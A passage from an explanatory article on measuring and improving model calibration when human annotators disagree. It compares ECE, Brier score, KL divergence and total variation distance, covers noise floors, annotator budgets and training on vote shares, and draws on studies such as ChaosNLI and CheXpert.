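The ECE is the average gap, 0.27. It doesn't depend on how we group the predictions, because the gaps all have the same sign, so none cancel out. To get an ECE of 0, the model would have to give all three comments a confidence of 1, as if nobody disagreed.

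Switching to a proper scoring rule does not help if the outcome is still the majority label. For the third comment, the Brier score is 0.16 if the model reports 0.6 and 0 if it reports 1. The rule correctly rewards an accurate probability that most of these annotators chose this label, and that probability is 1 once we have counted the votes.

Baan and colleagues tested the argument on the part of ChaosNLI that comes from SNLI, an older dataset of image captions. Each item has 100 votes, so they could build a nearly perfect model by reporting the vote shares. They compared it with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on SNLI in the standard way, before and after temperature scaling. The last column shows the average amount of probability that must move between labels to turn a prediction into the vote shares.

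| | Accuracy | ECE | Distance from the vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The vote shares have the worst ECE of the three, and classwise ECE gives the same order (16%, 10% and 5%). Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but hardly brought its probabilities closer to the vote shares. The researchers had chosen the temperature, 2.0, to minimise ECE on the test items, so no other temperature would have lowered ECE further.

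The low ECE partly reflects a coincidence. After scaling, RoBERTa's mean confidence must be within 0.03 of its accuracy, 0.74. An ECE of 0.25 for the vote shares means that the average majority share was 0.75. On average, the scaled model's confidence was therefore close to the level of human agreement, but the model was still wrong about individual items. It also gave noticeable probability to the least likely label, which people rarely chose. Temperature scaling led to fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

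Baan and colleagues simulated a realistic best case by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treating each label's share of them as a prediction. Two such samples had almost the same pattern of errors. RoBERTa's largest errors were much larger than those of the samples, with or without temperature scaling.

### A different panel, a different gold label

So far the gold label has come from the same votes that the perfect model reports. In practice it often comes from three or five people, and another panel might have chosen differently. If 60% of all potential annotators would call a comment toxic, the chance that at most two of five do so is

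$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{5}{i}\,0.6^{\,i}\,0.4^{\,5-i} \approx 0.32$$

Nearly a third of such comments would get the label that most people reject. The table gives this chance for other panels and shares. The last column gives the ECE of a model whose probabilities equal the true shares, measured on a large test set with equal numbers of each kind of comment.

| Annotators per comment | Minority label wins at 0.9 | At 0.7 | At 0.6 | ECE of the perfect model |
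|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 40% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16% | 32% | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.03% | 8% | 25% | 0.16 |
| 101 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 2% | 0.26 |

If each comment has a single annotator, a model that predicts the exact share of people who would choose each label has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, because a label that 70% of people would choose is the gold label 70% of the time. Adding annotators makes the majority label more stable and the model's measured calibration worse, even though the model and people's opinions haven't changed. ECE on disputed items therefore can't be compared between datasets with different numbers of annotators per item.

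Nie and colleagues measured how often small panels get the majority wrong. After 100 new votes on each ChaosNLI item, the majority label differed from that of the five original annotators for 25% of the items from SNLI and 32% of those from MNLI, a second dataset. The changed items make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the complete development sets, not counting any changes among the items they did not relabel. In one item, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original annotators voted three to two for "entailment", but the new vote was 93 to 7 for "neutral".

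Chance alone is unlikely to explain that item. If only 7% of people would choose "entailment", three or more out of five would do so about 0.3% of the time. We should expect a few such flukes among 10,000 items, but the new annotators had to pass a test and a training phase, so some of the changes may reflect differences between the two groups of workers.

### Why majority labels leave models overconfident

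A biased measure does more damage when developers use it to adjust a model. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect of fitting temperature scaling to majority labels. Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a temperature, chosen to give the best average logarithmic score on a set of labelled items. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme.

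Take a comment that 70% of annotators call toxic, and a model with logits of 3 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic". We can score the model's probability against the majority label or against the vote shares (lower is better):

| Temperature | Probability of "toxic" | Score against the majority label | Score against the vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
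| 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A lower temperature is always better for this comment when measured against the majority label, but the best temperature against the vote shares is about 3.5, where the probability matches the 70%. The fitted temperature doesn't fall to zero because the model's prediction differs from the majority label on some items, and extreme confidence on those items greatly increases the loss. The final temperature is a compromise, and Tao and colleagues prove that disputed items pull it below the temperature the vote shares would give.

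The proof assumes that the model already predicts the majority label on the disputed items and gives it a probability above its true share. The first condition matters most because, when a model predicts the minority label, majority labels raise the temperature more than vote shares do. A model that was usually wrong about disputed items could therefore end up with too high a temperature.

The error also grows with disagreement. If a model gives 0.95 to the majority label of every comment, it is off by 0.05 when the true share is 0.9, by 0.25 when it is 0.7 and by 0.35 when it is 0.6. This assumes that the model's confidence stays about the same however much people disagree. Tao and colleagues say the result is, if anything, conservative when models are less confident about harder items, but that seems wrong, because a model whose confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.6 along with the shares would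 have no error. Real models don't adjust that well, though. When Tao and colleagues grouped test items by disagreement, the error after temperature scaling rose with disagreement in all three dataset and model combinations they plotted.

They also built a toy dataset in which they knew the true shares, made of points in a plane in three clusters. Annotators all agree about the left and right clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose one label and 30% another, so every point there has the same majority label. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels and then calibrated it with more majority labels. They measured ECE against the majority labels and against labels drawn at random from the true shares, averaging over 100 draws.

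| | ECE against majority labels | ECE against sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| After temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |

After calibration, the model scores better on the standard test but is worse at predicting what a randomly chosen annotator would say. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the probabilities more extreme, and nearly all the remaining error was in the middle cluster. If the clusters are equally large, a model that was certain of every majority label would have an error of 0.3/3 = 10%, and calibration brought this model's error close to that. Two other standard methods, Platt scaling and histogram binning, had the same effect.

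On real data, the harm was milder. Most neural networks start out so overconfident that even fitting to majority labels gives a temperature above 1, which helps on both measures, though the temperature is usually still too low. For a large RoBERTa model on ChaosNLI, temperature scaling with majority labels reduced the error against sampled labels from 27.8% to 10.6%, while fitting the temperature to vote shares reduced it to 3.2%. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10H, where people mostly agree, majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and reduced the error from 5.0% to 4.3%, while vote shares gave a temperature of 3.18 and reduced it to 1.5%.

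*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, July 2026) tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI, and found the same gap in all nine combinations of model and data. In each, the temperature fitted to vote shares was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high and gave a better Brier score against the votes. The score improved by an average of 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. Replacing temperature scaling with isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, still left a gap in every case.

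Some of that gap comes from the design of the experiment. Dogah fitted one temperature to vote shares on half of the test data, using the same Brier score that was later used to evaluate it. The other was fitted to majority labels from a separate validation set, using the logarithmic score. If only the labels had differed, the temperature fitted to majority labels should have had the lower ECE against majority labels. Its ECE was higher in five of the six language cases, for example 0.24 compared with 0.04 for the smallest model on the MNLI items. The validation set was probably easier than ChaosNLI's disputed items. The models were also small, and their accuracy on the MNLI items was only 50–53%. Tao and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they fitted both temperatures on the same half of the data.

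### Experts who look like guessers

Majority labels on disputed items can also distort accuracy. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares an expert's answers to tosses of a biased coin. If 60% of doctors see a certain finding on an X-ray, another doctor with similar training has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority. On 100 such X-rays, this doctor's expected accuracy is 60%, and the chance of scoring 80 or more is about 1 in 60,000. If 90% of doctors agree on each X-ray, that chance is 99%. Random guessing between two answers has an expected accuracy of 50% in both cases.

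The expert's advantage over the guesser therefore shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10, and it would disappear completely only at an even split. The smaller advantage matters less as the number of X-rays grows. With ten X-rays at 60% agreement, the guesser would equal or beat the expert about 41% of the time. With 100, this drops to about 9%, and with thousands the expert would almost certainly score higher.

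Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists provided the gold labels, and three others served as the human comparison. The table shows results for "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers. The F1 score is high only for readers who find most of the real cases and raise few false alarms.

| Agreement among the five radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | GPT-5.1's F1 |
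|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

On the most disputed X-rays the models seem slightly better than the doctors, and on the clear ones they are far behind. The models hardly changed between the top and bottom rows. It was the radiologists' score that fell, because they were trying to match a majority of three to two. (On plain accuracy, they kept a small lead even there, with 67% against 62% for Gemini 3 and 60% for GPT-5.1.)

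For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 scored nearly as well as the radiologists overall (F1 of 0.66 against 0.68), but only half as well on the X-rays where all five radiologists agreed (0.35 against 0.70). Only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so this comparison is much weaker than the one for support devices. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of items and positive cases at each level.

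Disputed labels cause a similar problem in hate-speech detection. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts in the HateXplain dataset that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. Models were inaccurate on these posts whether they were trained on majority labels, vote shares or each annotator's labels separately, although the last approach made them suitably uncertain. In 73% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, the words they marked as influencing them overlapped substantially, so many of these annotators noticed the same evidence but judged it differently. A model can therefore have low accuracy on such posts without having missed anything.

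The coin-toss argument is itself limited because it defines an expert as someone who votes like other experts. If a biopsy later showed who was right, an outstanding doctor might prove to have been right precisely when outvoted, and disputed cases would then be the best place to find such doctors. The argument also covers only readers who give one answer per item. A model that gives 0.6 to an item and one that gives it 0.95 have the same accuracy, but the votes can still be used to tell them apart. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that their conclusion extends to scores based on vote shares, but they derive it only for accuracy and F1.

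### When the majority is the right target

A defender of the standard method can reply that it makes sense to predict the majority vote, because the vote is a real event and a forecast of it can be right or wrong. On this view, a model trained on majority labels may be well calibrated for predicting the vote, although Baan and colleagues ask a different question.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) studies an idealised case in which $m$ annotators vote independently on each item and their probabilities follow a logistic curve. A model fitted to individual votes recovers those probabilities, but a model fitted to majority labels learns roughly the probability that most of the $m$ annotators will choose a label. Its logits are too large for a single annotator by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{m}$. If each annotator has a 0.6 probability of choosing a label for a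 comment, the ideal forecast that the majority will choose it is 0.68 for panels of five and 0.98 for panels of 101.

Suppose a website sends each reported comment to five moderators and removes it if at least three call it toxic. If each moderator independently has a 0.6 chance of calling a comment toxic, the chance of removal is 0.68, and a user who wants to know whether the comment will be removed needs the second number. A model that outputs 0.6 is underconfident about removals, and ECE measured against the panels' decisions should penalise it. The same applies to any decision a group takes by vote, such as the verdict of a court with several judges. The majority label matters in these cases even when the comment or case is ambiguous, because the vote is final. This contradicts the claim by Tao and colleagues that calibration to majority labels matters only where labels are unambiguous,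 which is also where they say the two targets coincide.

The majority label is also a reasonable target when most disagreement comes from slips, as when trained annotators apply a clear rule, because the vote then removes errors rather than opinions. Cheng and colleagues found that a model learns faster from all the votes than from majority labels if developers know how individual votes arise. But if their assumptions about the voting are wrong, extra votes per item stop improving the model's estimate of the boundary between the labels, while majority labels from larger panels continue to improve it. Someone who needs only the more popular label, and not a probability, may therefore do better with majority labels.

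A third reason people often want the majority label is that they hope it is true. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) applies multi-class calibration to the vote shares themselves, a property that can be tested only with an answer key. If the vote shares are calibrated, then among all questions whose four answers got 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the votes, the first answer is correct 60% of the time, the second 20%, and so on.

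The majority vote is the wrong target when someone using the forecast cares about one person's reaction or the size of the minority. For example, a website that warns users about comments at least 30% of readers would find toxic cannot use a forecast of what most readers think. A forecast of the majority vote also has no definite meaning unless it specifies how large the panel is and who is on it, and datasets with majority labels often omit this information.

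A model that predicts individual votes is more flexible, because a predicted share of 0.6 "toxic" votes is enough to calculate the chance of a "toxic" majority on a panel of any size, provided its members vote independently. The reverse calculation requires the size of the panel. A 68% chance of a "toxic" majority could mean a share of 0.68 with one annotator, 0.60 with five or 0.52 with 101. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can recover the individual probabilities from majority labels, however many labelled items they collect, without knowing the number of annotators and how their votes depend on the item.

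## How can a prediction be scored against a distribution of judgements?

We need individual votes to test a model that predicts them. The smallest change to standard practice is to keep ECE but use one randomly drawn vote per item as the correct label, as Tao and colleagues did. A model that reports the exact share of people who would choose each label then scores well, as it should. But a model that doesn't distinguish the comments people disagree about from the ones they agree on can also score well.

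### Groups and single items

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 comments a 0.7 probability of "toxic". Each comment is labelled by one annotator, and 700 of the labels are "toxic", so the model is calibrated on this group. Perhaps people would split 70 to 30 on every comment, and the model is right about all of them. Or everybody might call 700 of the comments toxic and nobody might call the other 300 toxic. The model would then be 0.3 too low on the 700 and 0.7 too high on the 300, and these errors would cancel out in the average.

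If nothing else separates the comments, one label for each can't show which of these is true. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, show that a second label can. In their example, a model looks at X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. A second doctor's opinion on each scan reveals whether the scans are ambiguous or the model just can't tell the clear cases apart. For our comments, the pairs of labels would look like this:

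| | Both say "toxic" | They disagree | Neither says "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People split 70–30 on every comment | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| People are unanimous on every comment | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The pairs also show how much the true shares vary within the group, because the chance that both annotators say "toxic" is the average of the squared shares:

$$\text{Var}(\text{share}) = \Pr(\text{both say toxic}) - \Pr(\text{one says toxic})^2$$

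This gives 0.49 − 0.49 = 0 if every comment is split and 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 if people are always unanimous. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test models that report a variance along with each probability. Its example is Rubin's vase, a drawing that people can see as a vase or as two faces. A model that gives "vase" a probability of 0.5 for a set of such drawings should report a variance of 0. If the set is instead an equal mix of clear vases and clear faces that the model can't tell apart, it should report a variance of 0.25.

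Ahdritz and colleagues let a model predict a mixture of possible judgement distributions, such as "a 70% chance that everyone would say toxic and a 30% chance that nobody would". With $k$ labels per item, researchers can test whether these mixtures are approximately calibrated, and the approximation error shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$. The labels must be independent. If the same two people label every comment, their agreement partly reflects how alike they are. Some outcomes, such as the course of a patient's illness, happen only once, so they provide only one label.

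Baan and colleagues' standard, instance-level calibration, is stricter than calibration in groups. It requires that, for every item, the model's probability for each label, $f_k$, equal $\pi_k$, the share of people who would choose that label. No real model achieves this exactly, so we need a way to measure how far apart the two distributions are.

### Measures for a single item

On the ChaosNLI item mentioned earlier, 72 of 100 people chose "entailment", 25 "neutral" and 3 "contradiction". For now, we treat these vote shares as the true distribution $\pi$. Here are three invented forecasts for the item, with probabilities in the same order. The logarithms are natural.

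| Measure | Formula | A: 0.72, 0.03, 0.25 | B: 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | C: 0.72, 0.28, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | $\tfrac12\sum_k \lvert f_k-\pi_k\rvert$ | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Entropy difference | $H(f)-H(\pi)$ | 0 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Same ranking of labels | | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brier score against the shares | $\sum_k (f_k-\pi_k)^2$ | 0.097 | 0.061 | 0.002 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_k \pi_k\log(\pi_k/f_k)$ | 0.47 | 0.14 | Infinite |
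| Gap to sampled labels | $\lvert f_{\text{top}}-\pi_{\text{top}}\rvert$ | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Forecast A swaps the probabilities of the two less popular labels. The gap to sampled labels, which ECE averages when the labels are randomly drawn votes, doesn't detect this mistake because it depends only on the top label. The entropy difference doesn't detect it either. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. It measures how divided people are, and it stays the same when two labels swap probabilities.

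Comparing only the rankings of the labels identifies A as wrong but gives B a perfect score, although B is much too confident. It would also accept a prediction of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Rankings are also unstable when labels are nearly tied. In another ChaosNLI item, the premise is that an elderly woman crafts a design on a loom, and the hypothesis is that she is sewing. The votes were 35 for "entailment", 31 for "neutral" and 34 for "contradiction". If those are the true shares, another group of 100 people would produce the same order only about a quarter of the time.

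Baan and colleagues recommend total variation distance, which they call DistCE, as stricter and more informative than their other two measures, the entropy difference and the ranking. DistCE equals the largest gap between the two distributions for any label or set of labels. For A, this gap is the 22 points by which it overstates "contradiction".

KL divergence is the average extra surprise, per vote, for someone who relies on the model instead of knowing the true shares. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses it as the main measure because ECE takes into account only the most likely label. KL divergence ranks C as the worst forecast, because C gives zero probability to a label that three people chose, which makes the penalty infinite. Total variation distance and the Brier score both rank C as the best. An infinite penalty is sensible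 if missing a rare opinion would be a disaster, but a single careless vote can trigger it.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0.10 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.01 for C. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) studies how judgements about entailment change when a picture replaces the text, and reports the square root of this divergence together with total variation distance.

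None of these measures accounts for how far apart the labels are. If everyone rates a reply 5 out of 5, predicting a 4 is as bad under them as predicting a 1. Earth mover's distance suits graded ratings better because it multiplies the probability that has to move by the distance it has to travel. Predicting a 4 then gives an error of 1, while predicting a 1 gives an error of 4.

### Is total variation distance a proper scoring rule?

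Baan and colleagues cite Gneiting and Raftery (2005) when they say that total variation distance has the advantage of being a proper scoring rule. If we know the true distribution, the distance is zero only for a forecast that matches it. But *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the paper they cite, defines a proper rule by its expected score for an observation drawn from the distribution, and here the observations are votes.

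When there is only one vote, the distance is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the chosen label. Suppose 70% of people would call a comment toxic. A model that predicts 0.7 has an expected distance of

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

while a model that predicts 1 has an expected distance of only 0.30. This is absolute error, which we already know is not proper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that the best prediction under it is always 0 or 1. They also give a general method for making improper rules proper, which scores each forecast as if the forecaster had made the best report for that belief. Applied to absolute error, the method produces the ordinary error rate. That is proper, but it gives the same score to predictions of 0.51 and 0.99, so it can't reward accurate probabilities.

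More votes reduce the problem. The best prediction is the median of the vote shares that panels of a given size would produce. With five annotators and a true share of 0.7, the median is 0.8. Predicting 0.8 gives an expected distance of 0.167, only slightly less than the 0.173 from predicting the true share. But the rule also rewards ignoring small minorities, because if more than half of all panels would unanimously choose a label, the best prediction for that label is 1.

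| Annotators per comment | Best prediction when the true share is 0.7 | Minorities that a model should ignore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Below 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 | Below 21% |
| 5 | 0.80 | Below 13% |
| 10 | 0.70 | Below 7% |
| 100 | 0.70 | Below 0.7% |

Many datasets have only three to five annotators per item. If we choose models by total variation distance on such data, we will tend to prefer those that leave out the minority judgements we wanted to measure. This problem hardly affects the results of Baan and colleagues, who used 100 votes per item.

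### The noise floor

The Brier score does not have this fault. Let $\hat\pi_k$ be the share of $m$ annotators who choose label $k$. On average it equals the true share $\pi_k$, and its variance is $\pi_k(1-\pi_k)/m$. The expected squared distance between a random quantity and a fixed number is the squared distance from its mean plus its variance. Adding this up over all labels gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k (f_k-\hat\pi_k)^2 = \sum_k (f_k-\pi_k)^2 + \frac{1-\sum_k \pi_k^2}{m}$$

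The model's predictions affect only the first term, which is smallest when they equal the true shares, however few annotators there are. With one vote and a true share of 0.7, the average loss is 0.42 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.60 for a prediction of 1. With five votes, the losses are 0.084 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.104 for a prediction of 0.8.

*Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) explains that a measure can rank forecasts correctly from noisy outcomes if the part that depends on the forecast is a linear function of the true probabilities, because the noise then averages out. Squared error and KL divergence meet this condition, but the absolute difference does not.

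The second term in the equation is a noise floor, the score that even a perfect model would get. For a comment that 60% of people would call toxic, it is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/$m$ = 0.48/$m$. The last column gives the perfect model's average total variation distance, which falls more slowly as $m$ grows.

| Annotators | Brier score of a perfect model | Total variation distance of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
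| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 0.04 |

A model that predicts 0.7 for this comment has a true squared distance of only 0.02. With five annotators, it would score 0.116 on average and the perfect model 0.096. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, but most of each number is noise, so comparing scores between a dataset with five votes per item and one with 100 would be a mistake.

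We can estimate the floor from the votes themselves and subtract it. If $\hat\pi_k$ are the observed shares, then

$$\frac{1-\sum_k \hat\pi_k^2}{m-1}$$

is correct on average, provided there are at least two annotators. Lai and colleagues make a similar adjustment to the Brier score for groups of events that share the same probability, such as loans in one risk category. The correction is useful only as an average over many items. If three of five annotators say "toxic" and the model says 0.7, the squared distance is 0.02 and the estimated floor is 0.12, so the corrected score is −0.10, which can't be a real distance.

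KL divergence from the shares of $m$ votes over $K$ labels has a floor of roughly $(K-1)/(2m)$. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports that a model trained on ChaosNLI's vote shares had a KL divergence of 0.136 from the votes of all 100 annotators. When the model was trained on 80 annotators and tested on the other 20, the divergence rose to 0.171. With three labels, the floor is about 0.01 for 100 votes and 0.05 for 20, so the smaller panel alone would account for an increase of about 0.04, even if the model did no worse on new people.

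ECE with sampled labels also has a floor. If a group contains 100 predictions of 0.7 and all of them match people's opinions exactly, the share of matching labels in one random draw will still differ from 0.7 by about 0.04 on average. Averaging ECE over many draws does not remove this, because the gap counts as positive in every draw. Kohli avoids random draws by comparing the model's probabilities in each group with the average vote shares, but opposite errors within a group can still cancel out.

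### Separating group errors from item errors

The Brier score also shows how well a model distinguishes one item from another. Kohli splits it into the three parts that we saw for rain forecasts, with vote shares in place of outcomes. For the model trained on vote shares, the result was

$$\underbrace{0.005}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{0.171}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{0.247}_{\text{variance of the shares}} = 0.081$$

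The last part measures how much the vote shares differ from item to item, although Kohli describes it as irreducible human disagreement. If people split 60 to 40 on every item, it would be zero even though they disagreed on every item. It is also not irreducible, because a perfect model would have a resolution of 0.247 and a total score of 0.

The model was almost perfectly calibrated in groups, with an error of 0.005. The remaining 0.076, nearly all of its score, comes from variation between items that received similar predictions. The noise floor for 100 votes is about 0.004 for a typical ChaosNLI item, which is too low to explain this variation. The model therefore resembles the one that gave 0.7 to all 1,000 comments, though its errors are much smaller.

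### Comparing models with people

Subtracting the floor is harder for total variation distance, because noise doesn't simply add to the model's error. We can instead compare the model with a group of people doing the same task. Baan and colleagues did this with their samples of 20 votes, using a scale where 0 means identical patterns of error. Two such samples differed by 0.004. For RoBERTa, the difference was 0.688, or 0.611 after temperature scaling.

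This baseline scores slightly too well because its 20 votes are among the 100 it is scored against. For an item split 60 to 40, the sample's expected squared distance is 0.019 from the 100 votes that include it, but 0.029 from the votes of 100 new people. RoBERTa would still do worse than the baseline if this were corrected. On an item split 75–20–5, a sample of 20 votes has an average total variation distance of about 0.09 from the true shares, while RoBERTa's average over the whole test set was 0.26.

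A baseline is especially helpful when annotators disagree a lot. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares language models with human annotators, using a detailed set of labels and a coarser one. The table shows total variation distances.

| | Detailed labels | Coarse labels |
|---|---|---|
| One group of people and another | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Several models combined and people | 0.49 | 0.32 |
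| GPT-5 and people | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Randomised model and people | 0.75 | 0.59 |

On the detailed labels, two groups of people were almost as far apart as the combined models were from people, so the models' distance of 0.49 is less bad than it looks on its own. On the coarse labels, the models' distance is much lower, at 0.32, but it is further above the human baseline. The models may seem close to people on the detailed labels partly because the baseline there is noisy.

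Comparing two halves of a panel generally makes people look worse than they should. Each half has only $m/2$ votes, and both halves are noisy, so the expected squared distance between them is $4(1-\sum_k\pi_k^2)/m$. That is four times the expected score of a perfect model tested against the whole panel, so a model can beat this baseline and still be far from perfect.

### How many annotators are enough?

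Kohli studied how many annotators per item a model needs to learn from. Kohli trained on 2,179 ChaosNLI items, with vote shares from 3 to 100 annotators, and tested on 467 other items, always using all 100 votes. The two measures were KL divergence and entropy correlation, which is high if the model is more uncertain about the items that divide people more. Kohli repeated the experiment with DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations that people had judged safe or unsafe.

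The table shows how much of the possible improvement the model achieved. 0% is the result of training on majority labels, and 100% is the result with all available annotators (58 for DICES-990).

| Annotators per item | ChaosNLI: KL divergence | ChaosNLI: entropy correlation | DICES-990: KL divergence | DICES-990: entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
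| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

On ChaosNLI, KL divergence levels off at about 10 annotators, but entropy correlation needs 20 to 50 to level off. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes can estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which take more votes to estimate. With ten annotators, adding a third of an imaginary vote for each label closed 99% of the gap in KL divergence but only 87% of the gap in entropy correlation.

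These numbers apply to training, where a model can average out the noise over thousands of items. They may be slightly optimistic, because Kohli always used 100 votes per item to decide when to stop training. Testing a model on individual items can require more votes. On ChaosNLI, the entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with 20. Even a model that predicted the 100-vote entropies exactly would reach a correlation of only 0.44 if we tested it against three votes per item.

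Small panels also make people look less divided than they are. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, the true entropy is 0.67, but the average entropy of five votes is 0.56, so a model that correctly predicted 60% would seem too uncertain.

### More items or more annotators?

With money for 10,000 judgements, we could get one vote on each of 10,000 comments or 100 votes on each of 100 comments. In 2022, Plank called finding the right balance between the number of items and the number of votes per item an open challenge. Kohli's experiment doesn't settle it, because it kept the number of items fixed and let the total cost rise with each extra annotator.

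If we only want to know which of two models has the better average Brier score, theory favours more comments. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance in the models' true difference from comment to comment, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance that a single vote adds. With a budget of $B$ votes and $m$ votes per comment, the variance of the estimated average difference is

$$\frac{m\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B}$$

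For a fixed total number of votes, the standard error is smallest when each comment gets one vote ($m = 1$). If the variance between comments equals the variance between votes on the same comment, one vote on each of 10,000 comments gives a standard error about one seventh as large as 100 votes on each of 100 comments. The calculation assumes that new comments cost nothing to find.

In simulations based on seven real datasets, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for a fixed total number of responses, comparisons between two models can be more reproducible with as many as 100 responses per item than with fewer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the best split between items and ratings per item depends on the objective. It cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about binary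 comparisons, it can be better to spend a large budget on more items.

The choice of measure can change which model scores better. Suppose 70% of people would call each comment toxic, and one model predicts 0.7 while another predicts 0.8. With total variation distance and five votes per comment, the model that predicts 0.8 has the better expected score. Adding more comments only makes us more confident in this wrong result, but collecting more votes per comment would fix it. With the Brier score, the model that predicts 0.7 scores better on average even with one vote per comment, though we need at least two to estimate the noise floor or to learn whether people disagree about individual comments.

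*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide people. Suppose half of the comments have a true split of 60 to 40 and the other half 95 to 5, and we can collect ten votes per comment on average. The average noise floor is lowest with about 14 votes for each divisive comment and six for each clear one. This allocation gives a floor of 0.025, which is 13% lower than the 0.029 we would get with ten votes for every comment.

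Even that would require knowing in advance which comments are divisive. The study's predictions of how much ratings would vary correlated only moderately with the actual variation, and its models often underestimated how strongly people held opposing views. Comments whose disagreement was underestimated would then get too few annotators. It is safer to collect a few votes on every comment first and then add more where people disagree. With three votes, though, a comment that divides people 60 to 40 will still look unanimous 28% of the time.

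## How can a model be made to match the distribution of judgements?

Once we have votes on enough comments, we can train a model to predict the vote shares or correct an existing model's probabilities. Training can teach the model which comments divide people. Correction takes less compute, but it mostly changes how confident the model is overall.

### Training on vote shares

Training changes a model's weights step by step to reduce a loss. For soft labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score averaged over an item's votes. If a share $\pi_k$ of annotators choose label $k$ and the model gives it the probability $f_k$, the loss is

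$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log f_k = \underbrace{-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k}_{\text{entropy of the votes}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k \log\frac{\pi_k}{f_k}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The model's predictions don't affect the first part. The second part is zero when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest at the judgement distribution. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with vote shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that predicts exactly these shares has a loss of 0.90, and one that predicts 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a loss of 1.26. If the target is the majority label instead, the losses are 0.51 and 0.11, so the overconfident model has the lower loss.

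One randomly chosen vote per item gives the same target as the vote shares on average. In a softmax model, the slope of the loss with respect to a label's logit is the model's probability minus the target. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a comment toxic and the model currently says 0.8. With the vote share as the target, the slope is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training lowers the probability. With a single vote, the slope is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 if the vote is "toxic" and 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 if it is not. The average is

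$$0.6 \times (-0.2) + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.2$$

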